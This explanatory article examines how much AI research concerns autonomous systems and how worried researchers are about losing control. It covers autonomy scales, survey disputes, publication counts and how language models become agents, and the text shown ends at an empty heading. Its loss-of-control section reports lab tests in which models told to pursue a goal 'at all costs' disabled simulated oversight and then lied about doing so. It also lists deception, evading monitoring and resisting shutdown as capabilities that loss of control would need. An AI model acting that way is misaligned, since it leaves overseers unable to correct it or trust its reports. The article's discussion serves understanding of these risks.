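# Do most AI researchers work on autonomous systems, and how worried are they about losing control of AI?

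## What do "autonomous system" and "loss of control" mean, and why are they discussed together?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, from reading X-rays to writing software. Many AI systems only return an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. An autonomous system instead chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. The best-known recent examples are AI agents, programs that plan and act over many steps using a language model (the kind behind ChatGPT) and tools such as a web browser.

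Some researchers worry that autonomous systems could one day escape human direction altogether, which is called "loss of control". Others think this worry misunderstands what the field does. The dispute involves two factual questions that people often treat as one: how many AI researchers work on autonomous systems, and how worried researchers are about losing control of AI. People who think few researchers work on autonomous systems tend to expect that researchers aren't very worried. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on what "autonomous system" and "loss of control" mean, and both terms are less precise than they seem.

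### Autonomy as a scale

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Its scale has five levels, each named for the user's remaining role. The paper illustrates them with an example in which only the user's role changes. At every level, the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

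- Level 1, operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a page or completes a line of code when the user wants it.
- Level 2, collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. The user can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time.
- Level 3, consultant. The agent leads and comes back for advice. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over.
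- Level 4, approver. The agent works alone until it meets something it cannot resolve, such as a login screen, or an action that needs the user's sign-off.
- Level 5, observer. The agent does everything from the plan to the finished report. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and that's all.

This list does not include capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while a simple program that runs calculations unsupervised in the background has high autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of better models. Usage data from Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, give this some support. Across millions of interactions, the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The growth was smooth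 across model releases, which suggests that users had been granting the tool less autonomy than it could handle. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one company measuring the extreme sessions of its own product. Autonomy also depends partly on capability, since users won't leave an agent alone for an hour if it usually fails in the first five minutes.

Generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, is another separate property. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, efficacy and goal complexity. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity is how far it can break a large goal into parts and manage those parts together. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the two language models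 are old by now, but the pattern is still informative.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A system can be both narrow and autonomous, although people arguing about AI risk often treat the two as opposites. The most autonomous system in this comparison is a car that can only drive. AlphaGo, which can only play Go, is as autonomous as a language model that can browse the web and write code.

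These distinctions let us compare five familiar kinds of system against the Feng scale. An image classifier falls below it because it takes a picture, returns a label and stops, leaving no sequence of actions for anyone to supervise. An ordinary chatbot conversation is at level 1. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents and put chat assistants between levels 1 and 3, but notes that a single product can range from level 1 in regular chat to levels 3 to 5 in a "deep research" mode. The index relied on public documentation and did not test how the agents behaved.

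A driverless car is around level 4. The passenger names a destination and the car makes the driving decisions, with remote staff available for unusual cases. A coding agent's level depends on its settings. Staufer and colleagues found that command-line coding tools require explicit confirmation before they edit files or run commands, which makes the user an approver. If the user waives the confirmations, the same tool moves towards level 5. An agent left to run from Monday to Thursday is at level 5 if nobody can steer it during that time, and at level 4 if it stops for permission. A longer run means more decisions that nobody reviewed, but its length doesn't itself determine the level.

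People who study agents don't agree on what counts as "fully autonomous." *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium of definitions and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues rate Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, at levels 4 to 5. Both can be right, because scales of autonomy differ in what their top level requires. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system must perform all tasks without oversight, which no current system does. The Feng scale requires only that the user has no way to intervene in the task at hand, and some commercial products already come close to that. A count of researchers who "work on autonomous systems" therefore depends on the cut-off, and will be much larger at level 2 (the minimum for inclusion in the Index) than at level 5.

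### What counts as losing control

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science with advice from over 30 countries and international bodies. It describes loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think the outcomes could include human extinction. Others think such outcomes are implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

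The user of an agent at level 5 of the autonomy scale has given up steering it but can still switch it off. Loss of control starts when the off switch no longer works, or when using it would have consequences no one could accept. So people can normally reverse a decision to give a system high autonomy, and they would face loss of control if they could not. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link the two more closely, arguing that full autonomy in their sense already entails that the person in charge has lost control, and that it is undesirable unless designers contain the system's effects, limit its capabilities and align it robustly with what people want.

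Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control of an AI system. First, the system needs sufficient capabilities, including the ability to act on long plans, deceive people, evade monitoring and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Second, it needs a propensity to use those capabilities against human control, either because someone instructed it to or because training left it with goals its developers did not intend. Third, it needs the opportunity, which people create by deploying it with access to critical systems and permission to act on them. Autonomy is part of the first condition, as the ability to act alone for long periods, and part of the third, as permission to do so, but it does not give a system the propensity to act against human control. A driverless car, for example, is highly autonomous but has no apparent way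 to disable its own oversight.

In laboratory tests, models that researchers told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues treat such results only as early signs. In February 2026, they judged that agents still could not operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require. That judgment may soon be out of date, because by the figures they cite, the length of task that agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

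All this concerns what the report calls "active" loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight. The report distinguishes this from a "passive" kind, in which people hand over more and more decisions until their formal authority means little. Suppose a bank's loan officers are free to overrule a scoring program, but over ten years they stop doing so, and the bank then stops hiring people who would know how. This could happen without the program resisting anyone, and even if the program were an ordinary classifier rather than an agent.

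Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, push this line of thought furthest. Their complaint is that writers on the subject rarely define control before they describe its loss. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and so they make it a fact about people and what people can get done, where most other authors make it a relation between people and machines. On their account four things keep a person or a society in control:

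- the ability to set goals and to revise them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall goal.

AI could damage any of these, for example by distorting the information people act on or disrupting a supply chain faster than anyone can respond. Their main conclusion is therefore that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They add that AI well below superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, is enough for this to happen, and that the potential has existed for a long time.

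They also summarise an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) for how this could happen to a whole civilisation. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve human preferences today, but as AI takes over more of the work, incentives could gradually pull each of them away from those preferences.

Defining control as getting what one sets out to get is useful, but broad. Under that definition, many ordinary institutional failures count as some loss of control, and almost anyone could say they worry about it. A researcher might fear an AI's dramatic escape, for example, but dismiss the slow surrender of control or plain disruption. Survey results therefore depend a good deal on which of these the question describes.

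### The argument that joins the two questions

The argument linking researchers' work to their worries is roughly that most AI researchers build narrow tools, which have no goals of their own. On this view, the researchers know this and are not alarmed, so the alarm must come from people outside the field and deserves little weight.

A 2015 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, made a version of the case that many people have since repeated. It noted that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all recently voiced fears about AI, were not AI researchers, and contrasted them with a list of people who were. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of research, said that most of the people who asked him about an AI removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers or even computer scientists. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen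 Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a smart computer will form its own goals and have its own will.

Etzioni used "autonomy" to mean free will, which is different from the sense above. Staufer and colleagues explicitly mean only automation without a person in the loop, and Feng's levels work the same way. A level 5 agent without free will can still do harm while pursuing a goal that a human typed in, if the goal was badly put and nobody is in a position to step in. Etzioni's point is an argument against stories about machines that wake up and rebel, but not against this more mundane worry. Michael Littman of Brown University, who was on the same list of unworried researchers, also dismissed the waking-up story, but he took seriously the prospect of algorithmic traders crashing the economy, which is a worry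 about narrow systems with a lot of autonomy.

The blog Slate Star Codex responded with a counter-list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, limited to well-cited professors and respected industry scientists who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term leap in machine intelligence. The counter-list is enough to refute the claim that everyone worried about AI risk is an outsider. But two lists of names can't show how opinion divides across a field of thousands. Finding that out requires surveying a sample of researchers.

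In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions, usually over ten years or more. The details are in *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that runs its own surveys of AI authors. The only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, defined in a quotation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty Fellows answered. None said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, in an article whose headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

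A reply by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the same magazine within about six weeks. Its central point was that nobody had asked the Fellows whether they saw a threat. Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale, and Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Russell had taken part in the poll and ticked "more than 25 years". Etzioni had treated that answer as evidence that Russell saw no threat, because he considered 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell answered that on this reasoning people should also ignore climate change. They noted that the same numbers would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

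They also pointed to a survey in which Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers the missing question. More than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This measures concern about harm but not fear of extinction, since the milder category may account for much of that probability. Both surveys also asked about timing, and FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, reported that Dafoe and Russell's fuller analysis found similar results. FHI had an obvious interest in the matter, but the published numbers are consistent with its report, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level intelligence to have an even chance of arriving.

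In a gracious response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that claims about risk should rest on data. Dafoe and Russell would probably agree, but his data were not about risk.

The episode is a decade old and is little evidence of what researchers think now, but it shows how several separate claims can be mistaken for one. One claim is that few researchers build autonomous systems, which publication counts can test, at least roughly. Another is that few researchers fear losing control, which only a survey that asks about it can test. Neither claim implies the other. Russell thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away and worried about it anyway, and someone who builds agents all day may consider the fear silly.

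The claim that we can judge the size of the risk from what researchers work on or believe seems to me the weakest, as people usually put it.

Any danger comes from the systems people build and deploy, so the share of researchers working on them is weak evidence of how large the danger is. If one researcher in twenty works on agents that run unsupervised inside critical infrastructure, those agents are no safer because the other nineteen work on medical imaging. Researchers' beliefs about the danger are somewhat better evidence, because researchers know things about these systems that outsiders don't. But knowing how to build a system doesn't mean knowing how to forecast what a society will do with it. Passive loss of control in particular depends on banks, ministries and voters, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of those.

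### Who counts as an AI researcher, and how to read a survey of them

"AI researchers" can mean several groups, whose views may differ. AAAI Fellows are a small, senior group, and the most-cited researchers are a different elite. The big surveys of recent years, including those by AI Impacts, mostly sample people who have published at leading AI conferences, a far larger group that includes doctoral students and people whose work has nothing to do with agents. Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, see those models first, but they also have a stake in them and may publish little. Safety researchers, whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI, have thought about losing control of AI the longest, but many chose the job because they were already worried, so high concern among them is unsurprising. Some surveys also include policy experts,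 who may know a lot about government but very little about training models.

Which of these populations to survey depends on the question. Conference authors are the natural choice for finding out what the field at large thinks, but they are a poor guide to the views of the people closest to autonomous systems.

The results usually come as a median or a mean. Suppose a surveyor asks twenty researchers for the probability of some catastrophe, and nine reply: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 90%. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, here 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, here 16%. Most of the gap comes from the one person who answered 90%. Both figures are correct, so a headline writer can choose either. A median of 5% means that at least half of those who replied put the chance at 5% or higher and at least half put it at 5% or lower, not that 5%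 of researchers expect the catastrophe.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answered, here nine out of twenty, or 45%. It matters because people who didn't answer may hold different views from those who did. The median for the whole group would drop to 1% if all eleven non-responders would have said 1%, and rise to 10% if they would all have said 10%. Etzioni's poll had a response rate of 41%, which is respectable for this kind of survey, but 113 of the 193 Fellows didn't answer. Depending on their views, the share of all 193 who would have answered "never" could be anywhere from 10% to 69%.

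## What share of published AI research is about autonomous systems?

Autonomous systems account for well under half of published AI research on every available count. If the term covers only systems that act without a person approving each step, the share was probably a few percent through 2024, although nobody seems to have measured it properly. Estimates range from about 7% to about 21% under a wider definition that adds robotics, driverless vehicles, multi-agent work (several programs or robots interacting) and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error, with rewards for success).

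Most of that range comes from disagreement over which papers belong, so the counting methods matter as much as the counts.

### Three ways to count

The simplest method is to count papers by category on arXiv, the website where AI researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them formally. Authors file each paper under a category such as robotics or machine learning, but there is no category for autonomous systems or AI agents. A paper on an agent that fixes software bugs could reasonably go under language, machine learning, general AI or software engineering. arXiv does have a category for multi-agent systems, but it also includes simulations of markets and traffic that are not intended for deployment.

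Much of the answer can depend on which categories of papers are counted. *The Pulse of AI Research*, a personal project by untitledlife, covers 105,983 arXiv papers from January 2025 to March 2026 in four categories: general AI, machine learning, language, and the statistics of machine learning. Robotics wasn't among them, so a robotics paper could be included only if its authors had also listed it under one of the four.

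arXiv also holds only part of the literature. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, about 124,000 of the AI publications of 2024 appeared in journals and about 62,500 in repositories such as arXiv. The gap may shrink later, because many papers start in a repository and reach a journal or conference afterwards.

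A second method uses the subject areas that authors choose when they submit papers to conferences. Authors know their own papers better than an outsider does, but conferences designed these areas around techniques and applications, so they don't reliably show which papers are about autonomous systems. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists the papers accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), each with the one primary area its authors chose from 84. A paper on training language-model agents is listed under reinforcement learning, in a subdivision called "everything else". A tool for editing recorded driving scenes, which engineers could use to test driverless cars, is under computer vision. A paper that applies order theory, a branch of pure mathematics, to estimates of future reward is also under reinforcement learning, although it describes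 no system that could be run.

The third method is to run software over titles and abstracts. There are several ways to do this:

- Stanford HAI's software matches the text against a catalogue of 15,000 computer-science topics and can give one paper several labels.
- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) trains a model for each topic to predict whether a paper is relevant to it. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* lists AI, computer vision, language, robotics and AI safety among the topics covered.
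- untitledlife let an algorithm find 20 clusters of abstracts that share vocabulary, with no topics fixed beforehand.

Classification can identify an agent paper whatever category it was filed under, which the other methods can't. But "agent" has several meanings. In reinforcement learning it has meant any program that takes actions, including one that plays a simple computer game. In product research it may mean a company-branded chatbot. Authors also seldom say in an abstract whether a person approves each step, and are more likely to report results such as how many bugs their coding agent fixed. With coding tools, the user often decides later whether to approve each step, and that choice can't be determined from the abstract.

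None of the three methods covers unpublished research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that supplies several of the counts below, warns in its documentation that commercial and military work may never appear in open sources. ETO cannot know how much such unpublished work there is.

### Correcting a classifier's count

Classifiers miss some papers on a topic and wrongly flag some that aren't on it. When the topic is rare, wrongly flagged papers can make up most of the count. Sensitivity is the fraction of papers on the topic that the classifier flags, and specificity is the fraction of papers on other topics that it doesn't flag.

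The flagged papers are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of papers as being about autonomous systems, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%.

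Out of 1,000 papers, about 67 are truly on the topic, and the classifier catches 53 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 933, which is 47 papers. So nearly half of the 100 flagged papers don't belong. Even with a specificity of 95%, the classifier produces many false alarms because most of the papers are irrelevant.

If the same classifier flagged 4% of papers, the correction formula would give a negative share. False alarms alone should have produced about 5%, so a negative result means the specificity was higher than the researchers thought. For any topic that makes up only a percent or two of the literature, a small error in the specificity estimate can double the estimated share or reduce it to zero. Researchers also have to measure the error rates on papers similar to the ones they are counting, because a classifier tuned on abstracts from 2019, when few agents used language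 models, may do badly on abstracts from 2026.

### The narrow definition

The "autonomy" topic in ETO's *Research Almanac*, a dashboard of research trends last updated in August 2026, is the closest thing to a direct count of research on autonomous systems. It covers self-driving technology, collaborative and multi-agent systems, and related subjects. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports about 23,000 English-language articles on the topic between 2019 and 2024.

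Roughly 1.2% of AI articles published in those years were about autonomy. The share was about 1.6% among articles with American authors and 1% among those with Chinese authors. The overall estimate uses a total of about 1.8 million AI articles, which is implied by ETO's report that authors in China contributed to 459,932 articles, or 25% of the total.

This figure doesn't match the narrow definition well. It includes multi-agent theory and driving research that may not involve any system acting without approval. The most prolific corporate publishers on ETO's list include Bosch, BMW and Honda, along with Google and Microsoft, so driving research evidently accounts for a good part of the figure. The figure could also miss many papers on language-model agents, because the topic seems to be built around a different research tradition. The first error would make the figure too high and the second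 too low, and nobody has published the data needed to tell which is larger.

Conference keywords give a rough idea of how many papers are about language-model agents. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* counts the keywords that authors attached to 19,809 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The eight most frequent keywords are five versions of "large language model", two capitalisations of "reinforcement learning", and "benchmark". The eighth appeared 329 times, so no single spelling of a keyword for agents appeared on more than 1.7% of submissions.

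That cap applies to each spelling separately, and authors might write "agents", "LLM agents", "AI agent", "agentic AI" or "tool use". Splitting a topic across keywords can make it look much smaller than it is. The five versions of "large language model" each cover between 1.7% and 5.3% of submissions, but together they have 2,949 mentions, or about 15% of submissions if no paper used two of them. If ten agent keywords each fell just short of the top eight, and no paper used two, they would cover about 17% of submissions. A sensible guess seems to be that between 5% and 15% of ICLR 2026 submissions are about agents.

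Counting title words gives a similar result. Several large conferences usually release no keywords, so abinzzz (2026), a blogger who sorts top-conference papers by topic, relied mainly on title words for those. In the largest group, the most common words were "generation", "image" and "video", each in roughly a thousand titles. "Agent" was not in the top ten. However, this group probably leans towards computer vision, and a title count would miss papers about agents that don't use the word in their titles.

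### The wide definition

Robotics is the largest addition and the hardest to measure. ETO attributes 64,020 robotics articles published between 2019 and 2024 to authors in China. That is 26% of the total, which implies about 246,000 articles worldwide, or 41,000 a year. If all of them counted as AI, they would make up about 13% of AI research. Stanford HAI counts only 5,010 AI papers in robotics for 2024, which is 2% of that year's AI papers and about an eighth of ETO's yearly average.

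Both figures can be reasonable, because they count different things. Stanford HAI counts only AI papers that are about robotics. ETO counts robotics papers in general, and many of those concern motors, materials or control methods that predate modern AI. CSET's *Concentrations of AI-Related Topics in Research* also notes that robotics has been a mainstream field for longer than AI and that parts of it may fall outside AI. Anyone who quotes robotics' share of AI research without saying which papers are counted could be off by a factor of seven.

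The low estimate for the wide definition comes from Stanford HAI's 2024 figures. There were 13,970 papers on multi-agent systems and 5,010 on robotics, which together make up 7.4% of about 258,000 AI papers if no paper had both labels. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and driverless vehicles because neither is among the ten topics in the published breakdown.

A high estimate starts with ETO's robotics and autonomy articles, which make up just under 15% of AI research if there is no overlap. The figure for reinforcement learning has to come from another source, Paper Copilot, which counts 1,200 uses of the keyword at ICLR, or 6% of submissions. Adding the two gives about 21%. This is almost certainly too high, because it includes robotics that isn't AI, double-counts research on robots trained with reinforcement learning, and assumes that reinforcement learning is as common in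 the wider literature as at a machine learning conference.

In a hand count of the first 29 accepted papers on the ICML list, ordered by submission number, authors had filed four under reinforcement learning and two under robotics. Those six are also 21%, but with so few papers the margin of error runs from about 10% to 38%, even if the 29 are treated as a random sample. Only one of the six is clearly about language-model agents. The others include a simulator for battles between groups of software agents and a study of how novices can teach a robot by demonstration.

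The wide definition also includes a lot of work that involves no deployed autonomous system. The 2026 volume of the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, RLJ (2026), includes a proof about how much data a learner needs, a method for exploring "linear bandits" (a mathematical model of repeated choices with uncertain payoffs), and a language for describing board games. The researchers who wrote these papers may care a great deal about autonomous systems or not at all. Many other researchers now use reinforcement learning to improve a chatbot's answers to maths problems, where the program acts on nothing outside the conversation.

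So the wide figures better describe the share of research in fields that autonomous systems draw on. The share in which researchers are building such a system must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

### Compared with the rest of the field

The table's 2024 counts come from Stanford HAI. The 2023 counts come from the previous year's edition, and MUFG's *AI Driving Tech Research Leadership and Innovation* (2025), a chart pack from a bank, reproduces them in round thousands. The shares are percentages of all AI papers in each year, about 243,000 in 2023 and 258,000 in 2024. They add up to more than 100% because a paper can have several labels.

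| Topic | Papers, 2023 | Papers, 2024 | Share, 2023 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 184,000 | 195,890 | 76% | 76% |
| Computer vision | 115,000 | 118,490 | 47% | 46% |
| Pattern recognition | 63,000 | 59,050 | 26% | 23% |
| Natural language processing | 41,000 | 52,990 | 17% | 21% |
| Generative AI | 13,000 | 34,210 | 5% | 13% |
| Multi-agent systems | 11,000 | 13,970 | 4.5% | 5.4% |
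| Logic and reasoning | 12,000 | 11,500 | 5% | 4.5% |
| Robotics | 5,000 | 5,010 | 2% | 2% |

These shares differ from those in Stanford HAI's text, which gives 37% for machine learning and 22.4% for computer vision. Stanford HAI divided by the total number of labels, about 529,000, instead of the number of papers. The average paper has two labels, so the share of papers about computer vision is about twice 22.4%.

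Vision, language and medicine are all larger areas of AI research than autonomous systems. In 2024 there were more than eight vision papers for each multi-agent paper and almost 24 for each robotics paper. There were nearly four times as many language papers as multi-agent papers, even without the papers labeled only as generative AI. ETO counts nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses of AI between 2019 and 2024, roughly 10% of AI research and more than eight times its count for autonomy. It also counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models, or about 7%.

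Theory is harder to compare because it is a way of working more than a subject. "Logic and reasoning" is the nearest topic in Stanford HAI's list, but it includes practical software and omits most proofs about machine learning. The data-requirements proof in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* is both theory and reinforcement learning. No public count separates the two well enough to show whether theorists outnumber agent builders.

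The comparison weakens arguments that rely on most AI researchers not working on autonomous systems. Most AI research isn't about autonomous systems, but most of it isn't about language or medicine either. Apart from machine learning, which is nearly a synonym for modern AI, no topic in the table reaches half. In a field this spread out, only a minority of researchers work on almost any given subject, including the ones that have changed the world most in the past four years.

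### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The share of AI research about autonomous systems was probably rising before language-model agents became widespread. ETO's count of autonomy papers grew by 165% between 2019 and 2024. Among the ten countries that publish the most AI research, only India's total AI output grew faster, at 212%.

But the growth was uneven across countries. In China, autonomy articles grew by 268%, while AI articles as a whole grew by 119%. In the United States, autonomy articles grew by 28% and AI articles by 35%, so autonomy's share of American AI research fell slightly even as American companies talked more and more about agents. This may be because the topic mostly tracks research on vehicles and older multi-agent work, or because American work on agents moved into companies that publish less. The counts don't show which explanation is right.

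Robotics research grew much faster in China and India than in the other leading countries. According to ETO, the number of robotics articles rose over the same period by 86% in China, 80% in India, 14% in the United States and 1% in Japan, and fell by 19% in France. The number of language-model articles grew by 886%.

In the table, multi-agent systems rose from 4.5% of AI papers in 2023 to 5.4% in 2024, while robotics stayed flat. That gain would be substantial for a small topic, but the two figures come from different editions of the index. Stanford HAI's latest classifier covers newer subjects such as large language models and prompt engineering, so some of the rise in the faster-growing topics may come from better detection of papers that already existed.

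There is much less evidence after 2024, when agents became ordinary commercial products. Stanford HAI's and ETO's topic counts both stop at 2024. Conferences have grown a lot since then. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 submissions, up from 11,603 the year before, and AAAI (2026) reports 30,948, up from 15,532. Neither conference's official totals include a usable breakdown by topic.

This growth makes raw counts of agent papers misleading. If agent papers had kept a constant share of ICLR submissions, their number would still have risen by 68% in a year. A steep rise in agent papers could therefore mainly reflect growth in total submissions.

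ICML's 2026 workshop programme offers weaker evidence that the share itself rose. It includes a workshop on failures in agentic AI, the second edition of "Agents in the Wild", and a workshop on scientific agents for mathematics. Organisers propose workshops on subjects they expect to be popular, but a workshop needs only a few dozen interested people and a persuasive proposal, so the programme may not reflect the subjects of thousands of papers.

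There seems to be no reliable series that tracks the share of AI papers about language-model agents from 2022 to 2026 with one definition and a known error rate. Creating one wouldn't be a very large project. Two people could independently label 400 randomly chosen AI abstracts from each year, which would give each year's share to within about three percentage points if the true figure were near 10%. They would need to check the full text when the abstract left the degree of autonomy unclear. They would probably disagree often, and the rate of disagreement would also be useful to know.

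### Could "most" still be true?

Even allowing for classifier error, it isn't plausible that most published AI papers are about autonomous systems under the narrow definition. ETO's classifier flagged only 1.2% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024. If half were really about autonomous systems, the classifier must have missed about 39 of every 40 relevant papers, even with no false alarms. Under the wide definition, the estimate is 21%, so it would have to miss nearly three in five relevant papers, and that estimate is already on the high side. Among the ten countries that publish the most AI research, Japan has the highest ratio of robotics articles to AI articles, but even there it is only about 30 to 100, and some of the robotics articles aren't about AI.

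The 2026 figure is less certain, because agent work's share may have doubled or tripled since the databases' coverage ended. Tripling ETO's autonomy share would bring it to about 4%. For most published AI research to be about autonomous systems, agent work would have to have grown to more than half the field in two years. The ICLR keywords rule that out for at least one leading conference, because covering half the submissions would take more than 30 separate agent keywords, each slightly less common than the top eight, with no two appearing on the same paper.

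The share of researchers who have worked on autonomous systems can be larger than the share of papers about them, because a researcher who publishes several papers has several chances to cover the topic. If 20% of papers fit the wide definition and researchers chose topics at random, 67% of researchers with five papers would have at least one that fit. Researchers specialise, so the true figure is lower, but it could still be more than half. If 3% of papers fit the narrow definition, the same calculation gives 14%.

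So it might be true that most AI researchers have worked on autonomous systems, if that includes anyone who has ever co-authored a paper on them and "autonomous systems" is defined as broadly as possible. Someone who had published a single proof about linear bandits would then count.

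## Who builds autonomous systems, and how does other research feed into them?

A few companies train the models behind the most capable autonomous systems, and much of what they use comes from researchers who were working on other problems. Publication counts are a poor measure of both groups' contributions. A paper on cheaper training counts as machine learning even if every agent built the next year depends on it, and a company can build agents all year without publishing anything about them. Autonomous systems could therefore be a few percent of the literature and still be the main goal of the best-funded part of the field.

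### From predicting text to taking actions

Most of today's agents start as language models, which developers turn into agents in stages. For example, a company might want an agent that can find out why customers can't log in to its website and then fix the fault.

The first stage is text prediction. Developers train a neural network on a huge collection of writing and code. At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. The resulting model can continue an article about login faults, but it has no task to carry out. The research behind this stage is largely about efficiency, meaning better network designs and ways to get more learning out of each hour of computing. Little of it was about agents. Google researchers introduced the transformer,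 the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation.

A raw text predictor is awkward to use. If someone asks it why customers can't log in, it may well continue with more customer complaints, since these often follow such questions online. Developers therefore train it on examples of requests with good responses, and then on people's choices between pairs of responses. This instruction training turns the predictor into a chatbot, and it draws heavily on earlier work on summarising documents and answering questions.

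Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. For example, they give it a broken program, let it make a long series of edits, and score the result automatically. If the model makes eight attempts and two pass all the tests, the average score is 0.25, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A common method makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (their score minus the average), and the choices in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The score doesn't show which edits mattered, but over many thousands of tasks, the choices that tend to help become more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so people who compiled maths problems with known solutions or wrote software-testing tools helped make agents possible, whether or not they meant to.

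*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats both text prediction and reinforcement learning as sources of goal-directed behaviour. A model can pick up human goals and ways of thinking by imitating what people write, while reinforcement learning trains it to seek goals directly. If this is right, a model can acquire some agency before the final stage of development.

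The model still can't act until it has tools, such as a way to run code or send messages. In the simplest setup, an ordinary program runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, and the program carries it out, adds the output to the text and runs the model again to get the next step. The commands are code, so agents benefit from research on code generation, much of which was meant to give programmers better autocomplete. Our login investigation might also produce hundreds of pages of error logs. The agent can read them all together because of research on long context (how much text a model can handle at once), which may have been done with contracts or novels in mind.

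The last stage is longer runs with fewer approvals, which depends heavily on accuracy. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. It would complete 100 steps 37% of the time at 99% accuracy and 90% of the time at 99.9%. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide, but researchers who only reduce a model's error rate can still turn a tool that needs watching into one that people leave alone. Users can then switch off the confirmations, which requires no further research.

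Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a rough progression in how the company's staff work. They wrote code themselves in 2021–2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write entire files. By 2026 the agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents.

Progress on agents clearly doesn't depend only on the people who set out to build them, but a vision researcher doesn't become an agent builder because an agent later reads screenshots. By that reasoning, people who design graphics chips would work on autonomous systems too, and the phrase would mean nothing. Most individual contributions were probably also replaceable, in that if one group hadn't found a way to handle longer texts, another would have.

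### Where the building happens

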